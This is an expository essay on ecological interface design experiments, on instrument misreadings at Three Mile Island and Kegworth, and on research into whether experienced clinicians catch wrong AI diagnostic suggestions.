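For example, suppose a reservoir holds 1,000 litres at 40 °C and someone adds 1,000 litres at 10 °C. The temperature falls to 25 °C, although the reservoir now contains a quarter more energy (counting from 0 °C). An operator with only a thermometer sees the temperature fall and may suspect the heater. The ecological display shows that the energy rose, but proportionally less than the volume.

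To decide what to show, Vicente and Rasmussen described a plant at five levels: its purposes, its flows of mass and energy, its general functions, its components, and the components' location and appearance. Each level explains how the level above it is achieved and why the level below it is there. For example, a valve is open to supply water, which keeps up the volume so that the plant can meet demand. The conventional diagram shows the purposes and the components, and the operator has to work out the levels between them. Vicente and Rasmussen had earlier pointed out, in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, that people cannot see the most important properties of such a plant with the naked eye, so someone has to design a way to show them.

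Researchers found that teaching people the principles of PLANT did little to improve their performance. Drawing the principles on the screen might work better, because people can then see them when they have to act.

### How well people remembered the state of the plant

*Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) uses a method from chess research. Masters who see a position from a real game for a few seconds can reconstruct it far better than weaker players, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. They seem to do better because they remember meaningful patterns, not simply because they have better memories.

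Vicente wanted to measure how well a display fits a person's understanding. Displays were usually tested by having very experienced operators deal with simulated incidents. He criticised this method because the operators have often practised the incidents so much that they recognise them from familiar cues, so their success is weak evidence that the display helped them understand the plant. For his 12 "experts" he instead used graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering, who knew the theory but had never run DURESS. His 12 novices were graduate students who had never majored in science or engineering. On a 20-question test about the system, the experts averaged 14.7 and the novices 9.6.

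Each person watched the system for 25 to 30 seconds at a time without controlling it. In some trials it worked normally, and in others it had a fault, such as a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. In the random trials, Vicente mixed quantities from different recordings, so that together they broke the laws of physics. After each trial, the screen went blank, and people estimated the final values of all 34 quantities and said what they thought had happened. Everyone used both displays.

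The experts' estimates were closer to the true values than the novices' by 5.3% of the scale on normal trials, 3.0% on fault trials and 1.7% on random trials. The advantage on fault trials matters most here, because the experts had never seen these faults. Vicente argued that a fault breaks only one or two of the relations in the plant, so a person who knows the relations can still use the rest to organise what they see. The small advantage on random trials fits this explanation, since the mixing left a few relations intact, although the experts may also have had slightly better memories.

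People diagnosed events better with the ecological display, but it is less clear whether they needed theoretical knowledge to benefit from it. The standard analysis found no significant difference between experts and novices. When Vicente counted individuals instead, 11 of the 12 experts were better at identifying the exact type of event with the ecological display and none were worse. Among the novices, seven were better and four were worse. He gave this second analysis more weight because the wide variation among novices could have hidden a difference in the first. The difference between the groups only just reached significance, but it makes sense that a drawing of an energy balance would help people more if they understood energy.

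People remembered the settings of valves and heaters less accurately with the ecological display, probably because they had 34 quantities to watch instead of 16. But memory for these settings was only weakly correlated with better diagnosis (0.20), while memory for flows and energy was more strongly correlated with it (0.41).

Vicente also measured how consistent people's estimates were with one another, whether or not they were right. With the ecological display, the estimates were consistent when the system obeyed the laws of physics and much less so when it did not. With the conventional display, they were about equally consistent in both cases, so people had described a plant that obeyed those laws even when it did not. They did this because each relation Vicente checked involves at least one quantity that the conventional display left out, and they had to work out the missing values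 by assuming that everything was normal. Someone who does this in a real plant cannot notice that a relation has broken.

### Six months with two displays

In the memory experiment, people only watched. Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente then had people control a later version, DURESS II, over six months. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that both groups started up the system, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and unfamiliar faults. At the end, the groups swapped displays.

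People differed a great deal, but overall those with the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

*A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1998) reports that some people who used the ecological display learned little about the process because they treated the display as a surface pattern. A person can control the volume of a reservoir by following the rule "if the line leans, move the valve until the line is upright". The rule works because an upright line means that inflow equals outflow, but the person never has to think about that, so he gets little practice in reasoning about the plant. Someone who asks why the line leans when he has not touched anything is using the same display to learn about the process.

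The rule about the upright line works for any demand and any combination of pumps, so it is much more general than an entry in a table of settings. It fails when a flow meter is wrong, because the operator then sets the valve to make the line upright while the reservoir slowly fills or empties. To notice the conflict, he has to know that an upright line should mean a steady volume.

Changing to a conventional diagram at the end was a useful test of whether operators had learned how flows determine volume or only how to straighten a line on the display. The conventional diagram has no line to straighten, but an operator who understands how flows determine volume can still work out the balance from the settings.

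### When the plant became slower

People who handled unfamiliar faults better with a display may have done better with it on everything, so the result does not show that the display helps people adapt to the unfamiliar. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente made this criticism of the earlier studies, including the six-month one, in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*. They added that the same fault can be hard for one person and trivial for another. For example, someone may not notice a blocked valve if he is using the other pump.

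Hajdukiewicz and Vicente therefore changed the whole plant in the same way for everyone. Sixteen engineering students, eight with each display, each started up DURESS 80 times over about 25 hours. During most of the first 60 trials, the time constant was 5 seconds for the valves and pumps and 15 seconds for the heaters. In the last 20 trials, the researchers multiplied all the time constants by a factor between a tenth and ten, which varied from trial to trial. This is much like doubling the amount of water in the bath.

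The students with the ecological display were already faster before the change. Their completion times then rose by an average of 24%, compared with 43% for the conventional display. Both groups took about twice as long as before to reach the targets, so the difference came afterwards, in the time they spent oscillating around the targets. That time rose by 58% with the ecological display and by 112% with the conventional one.

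Hajdukiewicz and Vicente also measured what stayed the same from one trial to the next. Suppose a reservoir needs 8 litres of water a second. A student with a fixed recipe always opens the same valves by the same amounts. Another student may use one pump on one trial and both on the next, but always supplies the 8 litres. The ecological display encouraged this second kind of control, and students who controlled the plant that way adapted better. Most students without the extra information or the drawings relied on fixed actions, but a minority did well by working out what the display did not show.

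That minority is the best evidence in these experiments for an internal model in the usual sense. The other successful students may have needed much less of one. The ecological display shows flows as well as valve settings, so a student could see that a slow valve had not yet taken full effect and know to wait. Rouse and Morris warned that better information can look like better understanding. The difference hardly matters to a designer as long as the information is accurate.

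### When inflow, outflow and level disagree

Suppose a tank's flow meters show 10 litres a second coming in and 6 going out, but the level gauge is flat. The relation is

rate of change in volume = inflow − outflow − leak.

Without a leak, the tank should gain 4 litres a second. An operator who looks at each reading separately may see nothing wrong, because all three are within their normal range. On a funnel drawing, the mismatch is hard to miss because the line leans steeply but the level does not move.

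But the operator still does not know what is wrong. The inflow meter may read 4 litres a second too high, the outflow meter may read 4 too low, the level gauge may be stuck, or the tank may be leaking 4 litres a second. All four faults produce the same readings, so even an operator who understands the system perfectly needs more information to tell them apart.

A second, independent level gauge would help. If its reading rises, the first gauge is stuck. If its reading is also flat, the first gauge is probably right, and the remaining explanations are a faulty flow meter, at either of the two positions, or a leak.

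The temperature can also serve as a check, because it depends on the true inflow. Suppose water enters at 10 °C and the heater supplies 840 kilowatts. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes 4.2 kilojoules, so once the temperature has settled, it will be above that of the incoming water by

840 ÷ (4.2 × inflow).

This is 20 degrees if the actual inflow is 10 litres a second and 33 degrees if it is 6. The outflow and the leak don't affect it, because the water they remove is at the same temperature as the rest of the tank.

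| Single fault | Second level gauge | Temperature of the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow meter reads too high | Flat | 43 °C |
| Outflow meter reads too low | Flat | 30 °C |
| First level gauge is stuck | Rises | 30 °C |
| Tank is leaking | Flat | 30 °C |

If the second gauge is flat and the water is at 30 °C, only the outflow meter and the leak remain as possible explanations, and someone can check the floor for water. This reasoning assumes that only one thing is wrong and that the new readings are correct. It also assumes that the two gauges do not share a sensor, because gauges that share one would agree even when both were wrong.

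A calculated value can mislead an operator in the same way. To save the cost of an outflow meter, a designer might have the computer calculate the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. If the level gauge sticks while 10 litres a second come in and 6 go out, the computer will calculate an outflow of 10. The line on the funnel will be upright while the tank fills. The drawing can expose a broken relation only if the plant measures all the quantities in it separately. The operators at Three Mile Island had a simpler version of this problem because a lamp showed the command sent to a valve, not the valve's position.

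### Tests with faulty sensors

*Ecological Interface Design*, a Delft University of Technology thesis by Bijsterbosch (2015), describes an experiment by Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson on a simulated pasteurisation plant. They compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram, using either a minimal or a fuller set of sensors. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set. According to the title of Reising and Sanderson's 2004 paper, minimal instrumentation may compromise diagnosis with such a display, and the calculated outflow shows how this could happen.

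Noticing a sensor failure and identifying it may also call for different displays. In an experiment published in 2000, Catherine Burns varied how closely a display integrated related quantities. People detected faults fastest with a display that kept the quantities mostly separate, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, although it contained no extra data. Perhaps an odd reading is easier to spot on its own, but people have to compare it with the others to work out which one is wrong.

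St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, studied sensors that were inaccurate but had not failed completely. They gradually increased the noise in some of DURESS III's basic sensors, and compared an ecological display with one that had a separate indicator for each sensor. People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. St-Cyr had also used the display with separate indicators in his 2006 dissertation, *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design*.

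This result suggests that noisy readings don't make the drawings useless. But it concerns control, and a person can control a noisy system well without working out which sensor is faulty. Random noise is also easier to handle than a constant error. If a flow meter sometimes reads 1 litre too high and sometimes 1 litre too low, the funnel's line moves back and forth around its true position, and the operator can judge the average. A meter that always reads 4 litres too high keeps the line steady in the wrong position, so averaging doesn't help.

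### Advice based on a wrong position

The Delft experiment that Bijsterbosch describes combined a sensor failure with automated advice. Sixteen students and researchers in aerospace engineering, none of them professional air traffic controllers, supervised a simulated airspace. They could open a diagram of each aircraft's possible speeds and headings. Triangles marked the combinations that would bring it too close to another aircraft, so any combination outside them should have been safe.

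The aircraft symbols on the main screen came from radar, while the triangles came from positions that the aircraft broadcast. In the trials with a failure, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one, so its triangle was in the wrong place and the diagram showed a safe gap that did not exist. An automatic adviser, which supposedly used the same data, recommended flying through the gap. Three of the four recommendations in each of these trials were wrong. If a participant did nothing for 30 seconds, the computer would carry out the recommendation.

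The participants could catch the error by comparing the triangle with the radar symbol, just as the tank's operator can compare the flows with the level. The error is easier to spot when the two aircraft are closer together. If it lies at right angles to the line between them, it shifts the other aircraft's apparent direction by about 21 degrees at 20 nautical miles, but by only 4 degrees at 100.

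Half of the participants had a tool that lit up an aircraft's triangle when they pointed at the aircraft, and lit up the aircraft when they clicked on its triangle. Both groups could often tell that something was wrong, but those with the tool were better at finding the aircraft responsible. The difference was clear in complex traffic, where many triangles overlapped, and less certain in simple traffic. People with the tool also tended to inspect more diagrams and take longer to respond, which is reasonable if they were checking the advice more thoroughly.

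People who found the fault did not reliably reject the bad advice. Both groups often accepted it, with no significant difference between them. One reason was that people could steer an aircraft by hand only after the computer had given advice about it. Some therefore clicked "accept" or "reject" just to get control of the aircraft, then did what they had already intended to do. Counting those acceptances as automation bias would have been a mistake. Some people who met a sensor failure early in the experiment also became reluctant to accept advice, even in later trials where it was correct.

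The tool may also have made people less willing to follow the computer for a reason unrelated to the failure. Someone who can see all the safe courses can see several they prefer to the recommended one. This is a disadvantage if the designer wants people to accept good advice quickly, but it also gives them a ready alternative when the advice is bad.

### Objections to these displays

Critics have worried that an operator who sees a clear picture of the plant, such as a funnel, may forget that it comes from sensors and treat it as the plant itself. The designers reply that a display of several related quantities gives the operator more chances to notice a contradiction than a row of separate dials does. The experiments mostly support the designers, provided that the sensors are independent and the links between quantities are easy to see. None of the experiments shows that people are safe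 from a failure that keeps the whole picture consistent, as when all the airspeed indicators gave the 747 pilots the same false reading.

Some control engineers would rather have a computer diagnose sensor failures because, according to Bijsterbosch, they fear that people will overlook faulty sensors. The computer can calculate what each reading should be, compare that with the actual reading and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. The designers of ecological displays answer that the computer's model covers only what its programmers anticipated, and that an operator who has left all diagnosis to the computer will lack the mental model to step in when it fails.

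The two approaches can complement each other. In the tank example, a computer could easily detect the missing 4 litres a second and sound an alarm within moments, which is more reliable than relying on someone to be looking at the funnel. It could also rule out some of the four explanations if it had the extra readings. A person is more useful when choosing between the remaining explanations requires information the computer doesn't have, such as whether a maintenance crew has just worked on the outflow meter.

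The designers' reply also applies to their own displays. The laws of mass and energy hold for every plant, but a display based on them includes only the pipes the designer knew about. If workers have fitted a temporary hose between two tanks, one funnel will show water vanishing and the other will show it appearing from nowhere. The operator will see that something is wrong in both tanks, but he will have to think of the hose himself.

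These results may not apply to working operators, since most of the participants were students and the plants were small simulations. One nuclear plant display plots temperatures and pressures on a steam-cycle diagram familiar to engineers. *The Human Factor*, an article from the US National Academies, reports that professional operators did better with this display than with the traditional format, which is some evidence that the results do apply to them.

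Researchers also hope that such displays will help people keep or even gain expertise as automation takes over more of the work. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, another study from Delft, compares an ecological display with instruction as ways to learn air traffic control. The six-month experiment is a reason for caution, because some people can use the display every day without learning what it represents. An instructor could check for this by asking trainees to predict how the funnel will change before they touch a valve, or by freezing a sensor and asking which reading they no longer believe.

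## Three Mile Island and Kegworth: experienced crews misled by their instruments

In the experiments on DURESS and similar systems, most of the participants who faced doubtful readings were students, and their mistakes had minor consequences. Professional crews faced the same problem in two real accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania believed a lamp that seemed to show a valve was shut. In 1989, near Kegworth in the English Midlands, two airline pilots missed a gauge that correctly showed which engine had failed, and they shut down the other one.

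### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

In this type of plant, water at high pressure carries heat from the reactor to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The pressure keeps the reactor's water liquid at around 300 °C. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to judge from the water level in this tank whether the reactor had enough water.

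At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor's water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened. The reactor shut itself down seconds later and the pressure fell. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A reactor that has shut down still produces enough heat to melt its fuel, so the fuel has to stay covered with water, and the water was now escaping through the valve.

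A lamp on the control panel went out when the controls cut the power used to open the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, although the lamp showed only the command sent to the valve.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The level in the pressuriser rose quickly, which worried the operators. They had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. So they turned off one pump and cut back the flow from the other.

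### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

Physics Today, describing the findings of a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny, reports that the level gauge's reading was probably correct, though some people suspected afterwards that it had been wrong. The operators drew the wrong conclusion from it.

When the pressure falls far enough, water at 300 °C starts to boil, and the steam takes up about 15 times as much room as the water it came from. Suppose 10 cubic metres of water escape through the valve, while 1 cubic metre of the remaining water in the reactor's pipes turns into 15 cubic metres of steam. The steam pushes 14 cubic metres of water into the pressuriser. Only 10 have left through the valve, so the pressuriser gains 4 cubic metres and its level rises, although the reactor is running short of water.

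The pressuriser's water level alone could not show whether the reactor was overfilling or leaking, but the level and the pressure together could. Pumping in too much water squeezes the steam cushion, so the pressure should rise with the level. A leak at the top of the pressuriser lowers the pressure, but the level can still rise if the water boils. At Three Mile Island the pressure was falling. Physics Today reports the commission's view that the falling pressure and the steady coolant temperature after the pumps started should have clearly alerted the operators to a leak.

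According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, all four operators at Three Mile Island were Navy veterans, and BTW Media reports that the commission found the plant's operators did better than the national average in licensing. But the plant had been in commercial operation for only about three months. The simulator they trained on could not reproduce a rising water level with falling pressure, so they had never practised a case in which their rule, which was sound in normal conditions, failed.

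### A good reason to ignore a hot pipe

The operators also had a correct clue from a thermometer on the pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve. The plant's emergency procedure listed a reading of 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign that the valve was open, and during the accident the reading reached 285 °F (141 °C).

But this valve or one near it had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe was always hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the commission that he had found readings of about 198 °F in the logs from before the accident. He also knew that the valve had opened briefly, as it should have, and expected the pipe to take some time to cool. Both explanations were reasonable at first, but the second could not explain why the pipe was still hot an hour later.

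The leak had made the thermometer much less useful. A reading just above 200 °F is striking if the pipe is normally cool, but it means little if the usual reading is 198. Steam also cools as it expands, so even an open valve leaves the pipe well below the temperature inside the pressuriser. The temperature difference between a small leak and a wide-open valve was therefore smaller than someone might expect. The plant's procedures required operators to close a second valve, the block valve, if the pipe got too hot, which would have stopped the leak. But managers had let the plant run with the pipe above that limit, so the crew had learned to regard a warning sign as normal.

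The crew had other problems to deal with. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and one shift supervisor testified that at least 52 were always lit, even on ordinary days. Eight minutes into the accident, the crew found that two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Operators testified that a maintenance tag had covered one of the lights that would have shown this. Opening the valves restored the supply but did not stop the reactor from losing water.

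The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. According to Physics Today, the operators took more than four hours to realise they had been wrong to cut back the emergency water. By then much of the core had melted.

### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The airflow through the engine broke down repeatedly, which is called compressor stall, and each stall shook the aircraft. The pilots felt the shaking and smelled burning, but no fire warning sounded.

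According to the official *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the captain then took control from the autopilot and asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say "left", then said it was the right one. Nineteen seconds after the shaking started, the captain told him to throttle back the right engine.

The first officer could not later remember what he had seen on the instruments. The left engine's readings had fluctuated but were fairly steady for about six seconds, and Trimble thought the first officer might have looked only then. The right engine's readings were normal throughout.

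The captain later gave another reason for suspecting the right engine. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he believed that engine supplied most of the cabin's air. This was fairly accurate for some other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplies the cabin. In this account, his internal model of the air system led him to the wrong engine. However, Trimble doubted that the captain had time to reason this way before he acted, and thought it more likely that he had relied on the first officer.

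### Why the shaking stopped

The shaking stopped as soon as the first officer throttled back the right engine, but it stopped because the crew had just disconnected the autothrottle, which moves the throttles to keep each engine's fan at a target speed. After the blade broke in the left engine, the autothrottle kept adjusting that engine as its fan speed fell and recovered. When the crew disconnected it, it happened to have set the left engine to slightly less power than before, which allowed the engine to recover from its stalls.

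The captain remembered that the smoke and smell decreased when the right throttle closed, and cleared completely once the right engine was off. The smoke and smell had come from blades rubbing against seals in the left engine, and had reached the cockpit through the air conditioning. They presumably cleared because the worst of the rubbing was over.

In *When mental models go wrong* (2004), Denis Besnard, David Greathead and Gordon Baxter use Kegworth to explain how a coincidence can strengthen a false belief. When one event follows another as people expect, they tend to conclude that the first caused the second and that their mental model is right. As the pilots expected, the shaking stopped when they throttled back the engine they believed was faulty, and the smoke cleared when they shut it down.

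Their growing confidence was reasonable, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the pilots are 60% sure that the right engine is at fault. If they are right, closing its throttle will stop the shaking nine times in ten, and if they are wrong, the shaking will stop by coincidence one time in ten. When the shaking stops, they should be 93% sure. Suppose the smoke is then twice as likely to clear if the right engine is at fault as it is if the left one is. When the smoke clears, they should be 96% sure.

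The vibration gauges could have changed the pilots' minds. The left gauge was at its maximum, while the right engine had shown nothing abnormal. If the gauges are reliable, these readings might be 100 times as likely when the left engine is at fault as when the right one is, which would cut the pilots' confidence that the right engine was at fault from 96% to 21%. If the pilots think the gauges are nearly useless, so that the readings are only twice as likely when the left engine is at fault, they should still be 93% sure.

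### What the captain had learned about vibration gauges

The captain had flown 13,176 hours. He told the investigators that he rarely included the vibration gauges when he scanned his instruments, because he believed they were prone to false readings. This had been true of many older gauges, which picked up vibration from other sources, such as a rough runway during take-off. Airlines had removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which he had flown. Regulators had let some companies fly with the gauges disconnected.

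The captain had learned from experience to distrust vibration gauges. The gauges on the 737-400 were much better, because they filtered out vibration that did not match the speed of the engine's rotating parts. But his training on the 737 had not pointed this out, and he had flown the 400 series for only 23 hours.

Although the left vibration gauge reached its maximum within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, neither pilot remembered seeing high vibration, so the captain did not knowingly reject the reading. The display's design may have contributed. The gauge had a small lit marker instead of a full-length pointer, which at its maximum was close to larger digits of the same colour.

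The captain's experience cannot be the whole explanation, because the first officer missed the reading too. He had never flown jets before he trained on the 737, so he presumably had little chance to learn that the older gauges were unreliable. Both men acted quickly, contrary to their training, and neither had practised using these gauges to identify a damaged engine.

### How the mistake lasted until the final approach

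Trimble writes that throttling back the right engine would have been a proper way to find the source of the vibration if the pilots had then tried the left engine too. Opening the right throttle again would also have been a useful test, because the shaking should have returned if that engine was causing it. Instead, they shut the right engine down about two minutes after the shaking began. They could no longer compare the two engines at the same power, so it was harder to notice anything odd about the left one.

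About seven minutes after the blade broke, the captain began to review what had happened and asked the first officer what indications they had actually had, but air traffic control interrupted and he did not return to the question. By then the reading on the left vibration gauge had dropped because the engine was running at low power.

People in the cabin had better evidence. Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen signs of fire from the left engine. When the captain announced that he had shut down the right engine, some passengers were puzzled, but none told the crew. The three attendants said they had not heard him mention the right engine. Trimble suggests the passengers may have assumed the captain knew more than they did.

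When the pilots increased power for the landing, the damaged engine first responded normally, then failed 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. They could not restart the other engine in time, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

### Different mistakes about the process, the automation and the instruments

The operators at Three Mile Island trusted a false indication, but they also misread a level gauge that was probably correct and explained away an accurate thermometer. The pilots at Kegworth discounted a true indication. Both crews also misunderstood things other than their instruments.

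| | Three Mile Island | Kegworth |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Took a high level in the pressuriser to mean that the reactor had plenty of water | May have traced the smoke to the wrong engine, using knowledge of other aircraft |
| Automatic equipment | Assumed that the valve had obeyed the command to close | Did not realise that disconnecting the autothrottle had let the damaged engine recover |
| Instruments | Took the lamp to show the valve's position, and put the hot pipe down to a known leak | Did not take in the reading on the vibration gauge |

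A better understanding of the process would have helped most at Three Mile Island, where rising level and falling pressure together pointed to a leak, even if the operators believed the lamp. Comparing related readings, as an ecological display encourages, might have exposed the contradiction. At Kegworth, besides knowing how a jet engine works, the pilots needed to know what the autothrottle had just done, or that the new gauges were more trustworthy than the old ones.

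Past experience was a poor guide in both accidents because conditions had changed. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level had reliably indicated how much water the reactor held until the water began to boil. The crew at Kegworth were used to thinking of vibration gauges as a poor sign of engine trouble, but engineers had since improved them. An operator with good grounds for his opinion of an instrument can therefore still trust it too much or too little if he does not know why it was reliable or unreliable before.

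### Crews who doubted the right instrument

Other crews handled similar problems well, which counts against the idea that experience makes people cling to their expectations. In June 1989, five months after Kegworth, fan blades broke on two more Boeing 737-400s. On the first, a Dan Air flight, the captain looked repeatedly at the engine instruments and thought they were well matched, except that the left engine's vibration gauge was high. He trusted that gauge over the others, which seemed normal, and shut down the correct engine.

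The second aircraft belonged to British Midland. Its crew saw high vibration and a low, fluctuating fan speed on the right engine. They throttled it back and the vibration decreased. The pilots at Kegworth had relied on the same sort of evidence, but this crew had correctly identified the faulty engine. They left it idling instead of shutting it down, and landed safely.

These crews may have learned from Kegworth. In February 1989 the investigators had recommended telling 737 pilots that smoke could accompany engine vibration, and reviewing how pilots regarded the vibration gauges. The Dan Air engine also lost power by itself within seconds and kept vibrating, so the crew had no false sign that they had fixed the problem. The comparison shows that professional pilots could use the gauge, but not that these crews were better than the one at Kegworth.

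Accounts of the Three Mile Island accident usually credit Brian Mehler, a supervisor arriving for the next shift, with finally disbelieving the lamp. He reportedly noticed that the pressure was too low for such a high water level, and that the pipe behind the relief valve was hotter than those behind the neighbouring safety valves. The crew closed the block valve although the lamp still suggested that the relief valve was shut, and the leak stopped. Mehler was an experienced operator, but his fresh view may have mattered as much as his knowledge, because he had not spent two hours explaining the same readings in another way.

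A relief valve had already stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, in September 1977. BTW Media reports that the pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interrupted the emergency water supply, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. But the Davis-Besse operators then closed the block valve, and the core was undamaged. Their task was easier in one respect because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and had much less heat to remove.

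Pilots have also disregarded false warnings in flight. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending bad data to other systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report describes warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and too fast, while the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. The captain used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. Because the warnings contradicted each other, they were easier to doubt than a single steady lamp. But he could not stop a flight control computer from acting on the false data, and it twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people.

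### What accident reports cannot show

Accident investigators know which readings mattered before they reconstruct what the crew did. They can compare the pressure and the level for as long as they like, while the crew at Three Mile Island had to pick them out among more than 100 alarms. Dekker (2017) criticises "the bad apple theory", which holds that complex systems would be fine without a few unreliable people. Investigators who hold this view look for the crew's wrong decisions and treat them as the explanation. To understand those decisions, they also have to ask why they seemed sensible at the time.

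Trimble blames the pilots for acting too fast, but he also writes that only "an exceptional crew" would have questioned whether closing the throttle had stopped the shaking. If so, their mistake was due more to the situation than to anything particular to these two men.

Accidents are also a biased sample for judging the effects of experience. When a crew rightly ignores a faulty gauge, the flight continues and usually nobody investigates. In an invented example, crews face 1,000 emergencies with misleading readings. Experienced crews handle 950 of them and make a serious mistake in 19 (2%), while beginners handle 50 and make a serious mistake in 5 (10%). The accident files would contain almost four times as many experienced crews as beginners, even though beginners were five times as likely to go wrong.

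Incident reports, which also cover events that end safely, give researchers more cases. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, used NASA's database of such reports because misreadings of a system's state are rare and observers cannot see them directly. But the people who file these reports decide what to include, and a pilot who never discovers that he misread an instrument cannot report the error.

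Neither accident shows what beginners would have done. A beginner at Three Mile Island who did not know about the leak might have seen the hot pipe, followed the procedure and closed the block valve. Or he might have trusted the lamp, feared an overfull pressuriser and been slower at everything else. The first officer at Kegworth was the closest to a beginner, but he had 3,290 flying hours and was new only to jets.

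## Clinicians and AI advice: when expertise helps people catch a wrong recommendation

The operators at Three Mile Island could have checked the water level against the pressure, because physics links the two. A radiologist reading a scan with AI has no such link for checking the software's advice. She may know a great deal about the disease and the patient but hardly anything about why the software marked one spot and not another. Such software learns from thousands of labelled images, and even its developers usually cannot state the rule it follows.

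### When to side with the AI

Suppose an AI and a radiologist each judge whether a scan shows a tumour. The AI is right 95% of the time, the radiologist is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in 77% of cases. A radiologist who knows only these averages should defer to the AI every time, and will then accept every mistake it makes.

A clinician who reads 85% of scans correctly can do better than the AI alone if she knows where it fails. Of 1,000 scans, 900 might come from a new scanner, on which the AI is right 98% of the time, and 100 from an old one, on which it is right 68% of the time. If she follows the AI on the new scanner and her own judgment on the old one, she gets 967 scans right, compared with 950 if she always follows the AI and 850 if she never does. She doesn't have to know how the software works, but years of reading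 scans won't teach her that it does worse on the old scanner unless she also finds out which of its answers were wrong.

Medical expertise can help in another way. A clinician may be unsure about many scans but certain about a few, such as one with an obvious harmless cyst, and she can safely overrule the AI on those. Like the operators of the pasteurisation plant, she weighs her trust in the automation against her confidence in herself. Her expertise gives her an advantage if she is most confident when she is right.

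### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well radiologists resist wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the right category.

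| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even they misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

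A hospital might not notice this difference in its ordinary results. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases and these percentages held, the inexperienced group would be right 76.7% of the time overall and the very experienced group 80.5%. The hospital would have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong to find out who catches its mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the radiologists had more reason to distrust it than they would a good system. The experiment also compared cases with right and wrong advice but included no unaided readings, so it does not show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

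### False alarms and missed cancers

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

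This suggests that experience protects readers more than the mammography experiment found, although there were only a few readers at each level. The task may also have been easier for experts, because a false mark points to a particular spot, where the reader can use her knowledge of blood vessels.

Expertise helps less when the AI misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which the AI failed to flag cancers. The median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. A radiologist able to recognise a cancer on examination can still miss it if the lack of an AI flag leads her to look elsewhere.

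Warning people may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. The review also describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow incorrect suggestions on hard cases.

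### Colonoscopy without the AI

A clinician can check an AI only if she keeps the skill to do the job without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs that doctors were losing that skill. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen.

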